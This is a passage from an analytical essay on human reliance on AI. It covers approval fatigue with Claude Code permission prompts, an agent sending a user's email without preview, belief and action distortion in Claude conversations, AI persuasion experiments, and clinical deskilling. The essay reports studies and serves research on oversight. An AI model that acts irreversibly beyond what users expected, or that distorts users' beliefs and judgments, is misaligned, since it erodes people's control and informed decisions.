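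Other experiments have found that people rely on AI too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the United States Military Academy and members of the general public made an identification, received advice from an AI system, and could then change their answer. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. However, the participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, so the result may not apply to people who no longer do so. The experiment also didn't test whether people miss things that the AI fails to flag.

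*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that some patients used before seeing a specialist. The researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes which consultations had involved PreA, and did little better than chance. They also found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans between consultations with and without PreA. This is reassuring evidence that doctors did not simply copy the chatbot, at least where they still had to examine the patient and write up the case themselves.

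Nobody can give a general rate at which people follow bad automated advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, finds earlier research inconclusive on whether inexperience, mental load or time pressure consistently makes automation bias worse. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how far people have to answer for the result. A patient booking her own appointments, for example, doesn't have to answer to anyone for the result.

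### Approval fatigue

Developers often make AI agents ask for permission before acting. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask users to approve individual commands by default. Users approved 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone is weak evidence that users weren't checking the commands, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of them if 97 per cent were harmless.

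Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. They refused about 17 per cent of such commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests. This decline is approval fatigue, in which people examine requests less closely the more often they have to approve them.

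An automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both the check and a human's approval would have stopped 943. Human approval was supposed to keep people in charge, but adding it to the check would have raised the share of commands stopped by about half a percentage point.

Anthropic published these figures to defend a change to its own product, which is a reason for caution. The testers were working with a stranger's files and may have cared less about them than about their own, but they knew that somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. Users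 were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work they were doing.

Since 14 August 2026, new sessions of Claude Code on several subscription plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user or her organisation has set another default. In this mode, the automatic check replaces most requests for permission. By Anthropic's count, 62 per cent of users had already gone further at some point, by bypassing permissions or telling the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do nearly anything on a computer. Those users made a second-order decision, though perhaps a hasty one, whereas Anthropic made it for anyone who had never changed the settings. Such a user can reverse it with a keystroke, so she has lost very little authority, but she has to know that the decision was made. Events followed a similar order in the patient's case.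 People first stopped examining the requests, and their inattention then became a good reason to stop asking them.

People who approve fewer steps may still be paying attention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes another Anthropic study, in which experienced users let the agent run for longer without approving each action but interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual. Users of Claude Code also rejected 39 per cent of its plans, compared with 3 per cent of its individual requests. People may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous, but either way they have evidently read some of it.

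### Delegation regret

People can also delegate more than they meant to. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science undergraduates to complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files and send email. When the students had it draft and send an email to a professor, OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to them first.

The 20 students' average trust in the agent was 3.10 for the email task and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the others. Their wish for the agent to ask before acting was 4.65 for the email task and no higher than 2.85 for any other task. All 20 remarked that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for a user's regret that the agent acted at all, even if it made no mistake. The email task also had the lowest success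 rating, 3.70, so disappointment with the result may explain part of the students' discomfort.

The students had, in a sense, authorised the email. One admitted telling OpenClaw to send it once it was written, but still thought OpenClaw should have stopped for a review. These positions are more consistent than they sound, because a person can delegate the writing of an email and expect to keep the decision to send it, just as someone who asks a friend to draft a resignation letter does not expect the friend to post it.

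Higher stakes alone did not make the students want more control. The task with the highest stakes was to check which version of an assignment was ready to submit, yet their wish to approve the agent's action was only 2.40. The agent just identified the file, so the students could still check it before submitting it. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that students want more control when an action is irreversible and visible to other people. This explanation is plausible, but the study had only 20 students and its tasks differed in several ways at once, so it cannot separate these causes.

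The students wanted the agent to ask for approval, whereas Claude Code users approve nearly everything when asked. This is probably because an email to a professor is a single action that is easy to read and has an obvious consequence, while a programmer may have to approve dozens of technical commands in an afternoon.

### Doubling the output of a software company

Fatigue can also set in when people have too much to review, even if each item is readable. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague would normally review before they are merged. The study ran from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year.

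By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025. If each developer had kept the same number of hours for reviewing, the time available for each request would have fallen by more than half:

1 ÷ 2.09 ≈ 48 per cent of the former time

The median request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the time per line would have fallen further. This is only a calculation, because the researchers measured how long requests waited and what reviewers did with them, but not how long anyone spent reading.

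The number of requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many as before. Combining this growth with the reported shares gives a rough count for every 100 requests the company used to handle.

| What human reviewers did | Share before | Share by April 2026 | Requests before | Requests by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
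| Wrote at least one comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| Nothing | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three requests a month, and either approved the additional ones without comment or never saw them. The number of requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from 19 to 84 per cent.

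A reviewer who approves code without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing to say. Reviewers were also no more lenient with code written with AI. Allowing for size, it attracted about 9 per cent more human comments than other requests by the same author in the same month, and took about 20 per cent longer to get from its first human review to merging. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that such measures miss many defects and any slow decline.

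It is hard to say who decided that people should review less of the code. Late in the period, the company deliberately began approving some requests automatically. But the target was for output, and the count of merged requests showed the gain in speed but not who or what had reviewed them. A manager watching that number would have seen a success. The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on its use, so most firms will have changed less.

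A larger dataset suggests that the pattern is not limited to one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter and found that human comments per thousand lines of code had roughly halved since early 2024. The rate also fell for code written without AI. This may mean that reviewers are paying less attention in general, although comments per line would also fall if the code had improved.

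### What 1.5 million conversations with Claude reveal

People who ask a chatbot about their marriage usually lack the colleagues and procedures that catch what programmers miss. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, the website of Anthropic's AI assistant. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations and rated each one from "none" to "severe" on several scales. The lead authors work at Anthropic, and the rating model was a version of Claude. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, which is a fairly forgiving test on a four-level scale.

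Sharma and colleagues hold that a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. They looked for the risk of each. Suppose the patient has quarrelled with her sister and consults Claude.

- Reality distortion potential: Claude confirms, on her word alone, that her sister has been lying to her for years.
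- Value judgment distortion potential: she asks whether she is right to break off contact, and adopts the verdict.
- Action distortion potential: she asks for a message to her sister and sends it word for word.

Adopting the verdict and sending the message both hand a decision to the AI. With reality distortion, the patient may still decide everything herself, but on false information.

Severe cases were rare, with severe reality distortion potential appearing in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Anthropic's public summary of the study gives rates of about one in 2,100 for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions. Personal subjects carried much more risk than technical ones. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development,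 the most common subject. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. This assumes that Claude's rate applies to other chatbots, which they doubt because models and users differ.

The potential for disempowerment can exist without harm. Sharma and colleagues compare it to the potential a doctor has through controlling a patient's access to medicines and much of what she understands about her illness. Whether the doctor actually disempowers her depends on whether he acts in what she considers her best interest. A chat transcript seldom reveals a person's deeper values. If the message to her sister expressed exactly what the patient meant, she has lost nothing by having help with the wording.

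The researchers therefore searched separately for signs that the potential distortion had actually occurred, such as a user reporting that she had sent a message and regretted it. They found actualised action distortion in 0.018 per cent of conversations, which would be about 270 of the 1.5 million, and actualised reality distortion in 0.048 per cent. Some users who sent messages Claude had drafted later wrote that "it wasn't me".

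Sharma and colleagues call these figures a likely lower bound. A user who regrets a message may never come back to tell Claude, and because the study treated each conversation separately, it would miss someone who returned the next day in a new one. A person whose beliefs have become distorted may also not know it. These are good reasons to expect undercounting, but the true figures could still be lower, because the classifiers can also overcount and someone who blames Claude for a message may be excusing her own choice.

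Among conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs up more often than average, for all three kinds. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's words or adopted its value judgments and regretted it. But it stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still held them. Satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether users have kept their own judgment. This is also a problem for training, because developers use human preferences to shape their models. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 artificial prompts and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering replies.

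The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Two new Claude models released shortly before June cannot fully explain the increase, because it continued over months. Nor can a shift towards riskier subjects, because rates also rose within those subjects. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have begun to leave ratings. The share could also rise without any change in the risky conversations. For example, if 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are risky and 500 are complaints about simple failures, a better model that cuts the complaints to 100 would raise the risky share from 2 per cent to 3.3 per cent, even if the same 20 risky conversations remained. The data are not enough to determine which explanation is right, and several may be.

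Anthropic stresses that users ceded their judgment voluntarily, by asking what to do and usually accepting the answer, and were not passive victims of manipulation. That is a fair description of each question, but a person can choose to ask fifty in a row without ever considering whether she wants to live by the answers.

The study's definition of disempowerment also excludes some losses of authority. Sharma and colleagues count deference as disempowerment only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgments or actions that conflict with the person's values. A patient who let Claude run her life would not count as disempowered if it happened to serve her values well, even if she could no longer take back control of her decisions.

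### Daily users who report gaining agency

Many people who use AI every day say they feel more able to shape their own lives, the opposite of disempowerment. This was the most common experience reported in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore that used diaries, observation and long interviews. A father in Singapore, whom the researchers call Koh, had known nothing about support for his autistic son, or even what to ask. With a chatbot's help he learned enough to judge whether the clinicians were worth listening to. This gave him more second-order authority, because he could better choose whom to trust with decisions about his son.

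The gains seemed to matter more to these users than the AI's mistakes. An American business owner kept using a chatbot even though it had failed, ten hours before her meeting, to produce the investor presentation it had promised. Several others worried about becoming dependent on AI or losing mental sharpness, but did not plan to change how they used it.

Dismissing such accounts would be patronising, and the low rates in the Claude.ai study are consistent with most people benefiting. But the evidence is weaker than it looks. Google funded the research and employs several of the researchers. They chose committed users, so they would have missed people who had given up on chatbots. Beacock and colleagues caution that some of the gains may be illusory or may leave people less able later. People can also feel capable even if they have lost some judgment, given that Claude users approved of conversations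 that put theirs at risk. Koh's account is persuasive mainly because he describes something he can now do.

### Checkpoints, drills and expiry dates

The obvious remedy is a checkpoint where the machine has to stop until a person approves. Approval fatigue is a reason to have few checkpoints, and the students' reactions suggest putting them before actions that are irreversible and visible to others. But having fewer is not enough, because Anthropic's testers let through about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early in a session. A checkpoint also has to show the person something they can judge, such as the full text of an email before it is sent. Officials who review automated decisions about other people face a similar problem.

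People could also commit to an answer before they see the machine's, as the participants did in *What is Human in Judgment?*. This might protect a radiologist's judgment and, since skills fade without practice, perhaps her skill. But it would also take up much of the time the machine was supposed to save, and might lead her to reject more good advice. It would hardly be worth doing for the patient's appointments.

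AI systems could instead withhold advice when their predictions are uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that this reduced the harm from bad advice but increased false negatives, in which a doctor misses a condition that is present. People may take the absence of advice as a sign that nothing is wrong.

In a reliance drill, an organisation plants a harmless error in a system's output to see whether anybody notices, much as companies send their staff fake phishing emails. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands was in effect a large drill, and it exposed a weakness that the 97 per cent approval rate could not. An organisation that ran drills regularly would learn whether its human reviewers were still checking the output. Anthropic's test did not address whether drills also make people more careful,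 and staff might learn only to spot planted errors.

The 937 blocked commands suggest that more automatic checking helps against some dangers, but it does not necessarily reduce the burden on the people who remain responsible. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of software developers, found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of reviewing large amounts of code. Its interviews suggest that developers may turn to AI review because they are already overwhelmed.

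For private conversations, Anthropic proposes teaching users to recognise when they are handing over their judgment, and developing safeguards that detect patterns across a user's conversations. The second proposal fits the problem better because dependence builds up over time. But it would require a company to monitor how its customers make their most personal decisions, and some customers might reasonably consider that a greater threat to their freedom than the chatbot's advice.

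He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which code changes may be accepted without human review, and then monitor which code people no longer look at. People might not review more code as a result, but someone would have chosen the arrangement and could revise it. Similarly, the patient could give her assistant permission to book appointments that expires after a year or when its model changes. The assistant would then have to list what it had booked and ask whether she wanted it to continue. She might click "yes" without reading the list, but she would be asked only once or twice a year, and the assistant would stop booking if she didn't respond.

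## How reliance on AI affects skill and values

If a patient must decide each year whether to renew an AI assistant's permission to manage her appointments, she has a regular chance to take the job back. To use that chance, she must be able to notice when the assistant is doing badly and to manage the appointments tolerably well herself. If she has lost both abilities, she may keep renewing the permission for the rest of her life, and nobody else would notice, because her renewals would look the same as those of a satisfied patient.

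*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) divides autonomy within a domain, such as medicine or driving, into two parts. Skilled competence is the ability to make informed judgments in the domain, and authentic value-formation is the capacity to form values and preferences there that are genuinely one's own. Suppose the patient wants to see the same doctor each time. She lacks competence if she can't work out a timetable that allows it. If she has stopped caring which doctor she sees only because her AI assistant always lists the earliest slot first, her competence may be intact, but her values have shifted without her noticing.

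AI can reduce competence from the first day of use, because it seldom shows when it is failing. A radiographer who sees a patient breathing during an MRI scan knows the image will be poor, but an AI system can be badly wrong while reporting high confidence. Users therefore struggle to judge when to rely on it and when to check its output, which is one source of automation bias.

Competence can also decline over years of using AI, which is the usual meaning of deskilling. Buijsman and colleagues cite financial professionals who reported knowing less about their customers as they relied more on AI, and auditors who had worked mainly with support software and did worse on audit tasks than others with similar experience. They add that people can lose confidence in their unaided judgment as well as the judgment itself. A doctor who could still make a diagnosis but no longer trusts herself to make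 it will defer to the machine. Much of this evidence is weak, since professionals may misjudge their own decline and auditors who use different software may differ in other ways.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best direct evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*), studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The AI ran only on some dates, so the same doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these unaided colonoscopies with those from the three months before the AI arrived. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

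Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed.

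Something other than the AI may have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which would reduce the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would increase it, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for both. Other changes are harder to adjust for. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and the new patients may have differed in unrecorded ways. The clinic with the highest initial detection rate, 39.7 per cent, also had the largest fall, as one would expect if its initial rate had been partly luck.

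Even if the AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. These doctors averaged 27.6 years of experience and are unlikely to have forgotten within a few months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way, but the distinction matters for whether doctors could take the task back, because attention probably recovers faster than ability.

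*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether doctors can resume the task without AI. The study followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. Its rates count patients with at least one polyp of five millimetres or more, so they are not directly comparable with the Polish rates.

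| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate barely changed. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, and their rate without it afterward did not differ significantly from their original rate. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they did unaided colonoscopies, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. They suggest that the Polish effect may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI, in which case both results could be right.

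The Norwegian trial does not rule out deskilling. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final stage. That stage came an average of 17 months after the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

Other results are mildly reassuring. Okumura and colleagues, as summarised by Pedersen and colleagues, found that detection without AI held up over three years. An editorial on their study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees taught with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but it studied only six endoscopists. The review *Augmentation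 or erosion?* searched for direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians and found only the Polish study. Lasting deskilling in medicine is therefore plausible, but there is little evidence for it.

Studies may also overstate the benefit of AI if they compare doctors' results with and without it after the doctors have become used to it. Once the Polish clinics had AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients with it and 22.4 per cent without it, so a trial run in those months would have shown an improvement of about three points. But the rate with AI was no better than the doctors' own rate before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues think a similar decline in unassisted performance may explain part of the benefit reported in randomised trials. If so, AI could seem increasingly worth relying on because the people it assists are getting worse at working without it.

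### Learning from a language model

People can also fail to acquire a skill. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment by Darvishi and colleagues (2024), in which students gave feedback on one another's work with the help of AI prompts. When the researchers removed the AI, the students' comments became shorter and more generic. This suggests that the students had not learned to do alone what the AI had been helping them do, though it does not prove that the AI harmed them, because people usually do worse without a useful tool.

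*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment in which AI systems and humans tried to change strangers' views on British policy issues in text conversations. The humans included 56 elite competitive debaters, and the AI was more persuasive than they were. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person's views, and read what the AI would have written at any point.

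After coaching, the debaters wrote more like the AI, with messages that were 19 per cent longer and 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only one percentage point, and the confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.5 to a rise of 2.5, so it isn't clear that they became more persuasive. The coaching lasted only eight hours. The researchers also did not bring back a group of uncoached debaters for comparison, so they can't separate the effect of the coaching from that of practice.

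The AI's advantage over the coached debaters may have come from writing more, and faster, than people can. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced nearly 300 in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than the debaters. Practice can restore a skill lost through disuse, but it can't make a person write that fast. Someone who goes back to arguing her own case might therefore still lose to anyone who lets an AI do it.

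Neither experiment followed anyone for years, and the tasks were narrow, but the results suggest that how people use AI may affect how well they later work without it. Only the students, who had AI help while doing the work, saw their performance fall once they worked alone. The debaters did the work themselves and consulted the AI afterwards.

### Information and standards

AI influences what a person wants as well as what she can do. An AI assistant that tells a patient one specialist can see her in a week and another in a month informs her about her options. It changes the standard by which she compares them if it leads her to care more about a short wait than about seeing someone who knows her history. The two effects often occur together, because advice that focuses on waiting times also implies that they matter most.

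People are more likely to notice that an AI gave them false information than that it changed their standards. If an assistant tells a patient that a specialist can see her soon, and the wait turns out to be two months, she will discover the error. But if using the assistant has led her to value early appointments, each one seems to confirm that it works well, because she now judges it by the standard it gave her. Buijsman and colleagues argue for this reason that lost competence is easier to repair than distorted values. Removing the AI may be enough to restore competence, but people whose values have changed may resist changing them back.

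A change of standard can also be legitimate. The patient's doctor might persuade her that, for her condition, a quick appointment matters more than a familiar face. Buijsman and colleagues require at least that the person be able to become aware of the change, so that she can judge whether it fits who she is. Other philosophers have proposed more demanding tests of whether a value is one's own. The doctor's argument meets the awareness condition because the patient knows that she heard it and could have rejected it. With a list that always starts with the earliest slot, she has no argument to consider and may not notice that her standard has changed.

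Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI can be more persuasive than skilled humans. They ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. On a 100-point scale of agreement with a policy, elite debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral conversation did, and AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Of those who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over a neutral conversation, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

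It is less clear that the AI changed anyone's standards. The researchers instructed it to persuade by providing information, and the number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted the effect. A participant who already wanted shorter hospital waiting lists might have come to support a policy because the AI told her it would shorten them. A donor may have cared about children all along and only learned what her money could do. Their values would then be unchanged, but their autonomy might still have been affected, because the accuracy of the claims made little difference to how persuasive they were. When more of the claims were inaccurate, people were hardly more likely to feel that their conversation partner had made things up.

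The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The participants were paid volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes on a conversation, and many people would not give a persuasive stranger that long. One conversation therefore seems unlikely to change anyone's values substantially. The experiment can't show what years of daily conversation with the same assistant would do.

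An experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), cited by Buijsman and colleagues, comes closer to showing people's standards changing without their noticing. Participants wrote about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant that secretly favoured one side. They tended to argue for that side and to agree with it when asked for their own opinion afterwards. Only 10 per cent noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30 per cent when it contradicted that view. Buijsman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who had received biased AI help with medical images went on making the same errors without it. This is better evidence of damaged competence than of changed values, because reading an image correctly is a matter of skill.

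Loss of skill may make people's preferences easier to influence. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, discusses the endowment effect, people's tendency to value things more once they own them. Researchers have found that this effect weakens as people gain trading experience, so those who know a domain well may be harder to steer in it. Koralus fears that AI could steer choices on a large scale through how it frames them, producing an "autocomplete for life". But he also mentions an analysis that, after correcting for unpublished results, found no evidence that such framing works, so it may have less influence than he fears.

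### Forgetting how to steer by the stars

Deskilling doesn't always reduce autonomy. A sailor who uses GPS may forget how to find her position from the stars, but she can sail to more places, and more safely, than before. She loses very little that matters to her if she only wants to reach the harbour, but she loses more if she values the old skill for its own sake, as some sailors do. Buijsman and colleagues accept that people often give up independence in one task to gain autonomy in pursuing larger goals, and they see little harm in a programmer writing worse code alone but better code with AI. Koralus goes further and argues that refusing such help has its own downside, because people who face increasingly complicated choices without it may become ineffective.

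A sailor who relies on GPS must still be able to judge it and replace it. She has to notice the error if the receiver places her ten miles inland, and she needs another way home if it fails. She can do both without celestial navigation, by comparing her position with the coastline and the depth of the water and by carrying a second receiver or a chart. But a second receiver does not help if someone is jamming the signal, and far from land she may have no coastline to check. She would then need celestial navigation, so whether a skill is dispensable depends on the voyage and on what else is on board.

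Calculators are a similar case. Buijsman and colleagues see little harm in adults losing their mental arithmetic, because calculators are very reliable and their serious failures are easy to spot. They still want children to learn arithmetic first, because learning it gives children a general sense of number. A shopper with that sense will notice when a bill is ten times too high, even if she can't add it up herself.

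Judging a result sometimes takes much less skill than producing it. A diner can tell that a meal is bad without knowing how to cook, and a patient can tell that she can't make a nine o'clock appointment. But if an AI overlooks an adenoma, nothing on the screen looks wrong, and only someone who could have found it unaided is likely to notice. Deskilling most threatens a person's authority when judging the work takes the same skill as doing it, because she loses the ability to judge the machine as well as the ability to do without it.

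Who keeps the skill also matters. Most patients have never been able to read a scan, and they depend on doctors who can. A society can let most of its members forget a skill if enough specialists keep it and people can reach them. If the specialists lose it too, patients will still have the right to a second opinion, but every opinion will come from a machine or from someone who relies on one.

### Designing for competence and reflection

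Buijsman and colleagues propose four kinds of design to protect competence and values.

Buijsman and colleagues' first proposal is to warn people when an AI system may be wrong, for example because a case differs from those in its training data. They discuss NarxCare, an American system that estimates whether a patient who asks for opioids may be addicted. It searches the patient's history of medicine purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet. A note that a vet had prescribed them would give the doctor a reason to doubt the result. Such warnings seem more promising than current methods of explaining AI outputs, which have not helped users to reject wrong answers more often. But Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that evidence for the warnings is still lacking, and users might learn to dismiss them as they do approval requests.

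They also recommend giving people their own work instead of having them correct a machine's. In one study they cite, the quality of problem-solving was 23 per cent lower among consultants who started from a language model's draft than among those who wrote the report themselves. In a breast-screening study, by contrast, one radiologist and one AI system read each mammogram separately, and either could refer the patient for further tests. Together they detected more cancers than the usual two radiologists, with less work. The radiologist also kept practising, because she never saw the AI's answer. But the AI replaced one of the two human readers, so the profession as a whole would get about half as much practice.

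Where people and AI have to share a task, Buijsman and colleagues suggest regular periods of unaided work, like the training that pilots must complete. In the Polish clinics, doctors did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after its introduction, far more practice than most training schemes would require, but still found fewer adenomas. If AI caused the decline, unaided work is not enough by itself. Doctors may also need to learn what they missed, which they seldom find out in their ordinary work.

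To protect people's values, they propose "positive friction", meaning small interruptions that make people reflect, and systems that adapt to the user's values so that the user doesn't drift towards the system's. But an adaptive system has to infer those values. If it learns from the patient's past bookings, it will conclude that she prefers early slots, even though she may have chosen them because it listed them first. Koralus would rather have AI ask questions that help people think for themselves. Once a year, an assistant might ask the patient how much she minds seeing a different doctor, before showing her any appointments. Answering would take a minute and might help her realise that she still minds.

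### Which skills to keep

All these measures require knowing which skills are worth protecting, and fast change makes that harder to find out in time. This is Collingridge's dilemma applied to human abilities. People may lose the skills they need to catch a system's failures while they are still learning what those failures are.

The colonoscopy research shows how long it can take to find out whether AI weakens a skill. The Polish clinics introduced AI in late 2021, and if it reduced the doctors' detection rate, it did so within a few months. Budzyń and colleagues published their results in August 2025, and Pedersen and colleagues published theirs in June 2026. Four and a half years after the AI arrived, researchers still disagree about whether it weakened a single skill in one procedure. A hospital that waited for the answer before deciding how to train its doctors would have trained doctors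 for several years in the meantime.

A profession can also lose a skill without anyone noticing for a long time. The 19 Polish doctors learned to examine the bowel long before they had AI, and doctors like them can correct its mistakes and teach others to do so. If their successors never fully learn, the loss may become obvious only as the older doctors retire, when fewer people are left who can teach the skill. As the AI improves, it also makes fewer mistakes, so the successors get less practice in finding them.

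Rapid progress also has the opposite effect of making some skills unnecessary sooner. A hospital may spend heavily on preserving a skill that next year's model makes optional. But keeping a skill that nobody turns out to need wastes only some hours of training, whereas rebuilding one that everybody has lost could take years, and would be harder still with nobody to teach it. While it remains uncertain which skills matter, there is a good case for keeping more of them than seem necessary, at least among a few people, so that a patient who cannot check her own scan has somebody to ask.

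## Automated decisions by institutions and the right to contest them

The specialist whom a patient asks for help usually works for an institution, and institutions use software to decide many questions about the people they serve. If the patient asks her council to pay for taxis to her appointments, the council makes the decision, as it always has. She can still have a say by giving her side beforehand and contesting the result afterwards. Contestation means bringing a challenge to someone who can understand the decision and change it. An institution that automates its decisions may keep these opportunities or remove them, sometimes unintentionally.

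### An application for taxi fares

Suppose the council scores applicants with an AI system that starts with data from the clinic, where the patient attended all twelve of her appointments last year. The record is accurate, but it doesn't show that her sister drove her to every one and has since moved away, and nobody asks the patient about her circumstances.

The system then turns the data into a score. Its supplier trained it to predict who will miss appointments, because clinics record missed appointments and nobody records how hard a journey is. She scores 31 out of 100. She may have a lot to say about whether missing appointments is a fair measure of needing a taxi, but the supplier chose that measure before she applied.

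The system recommends refusing anyone who scores below 40. The council's managers chose that cutoff because the budget would cover roughly the number of people above it. So when the council refuses an applicant because of its budget, it presents the refusal as a finding about her needs.

An official has to sign off each recommendation. He handles sixty applications in a seven-hour day, or seven minutes each. He can agree with a click, but to overrule the system he has to write a justification. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of human organisations for the range of instructions that people carry out without thinking critically about them. They worry about AI agents that pass tasks down a chain in this way, but the term fits the official too, because nothing about a score of 31 gives him a reason to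 stop and question it.

The patient learns from a letter that she does not meet the criteria. The letter doesn't mention a score, so she doesn't know that her good attendance counted against her. She appeals and tells the panel about her sister. The panel checks whether the council applied its criteria correctly, finds that it did, and dismisses the appeal. It can correct a miscalculation but cannot change what the system predicts.

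Everyone followed the procedure, and the outcome might have been different if the form had asked how she travelled. A council using a paper form and a points table could have treated her just as badly without AI, but a clerk could at least have told her which points she lacked.

### Danaher on rule by algorithm

The philosopher John Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that automated decisions can lack the legitimacy public bodies need to have rightful authority over people's lives. By "algocracy" he means a system of government in which algorithms organise the information used to make decisions, which limits how people can take part in them. A tax office that lets a program choose whom to audit is already partly an algocracy, even if humans send the audit letters.

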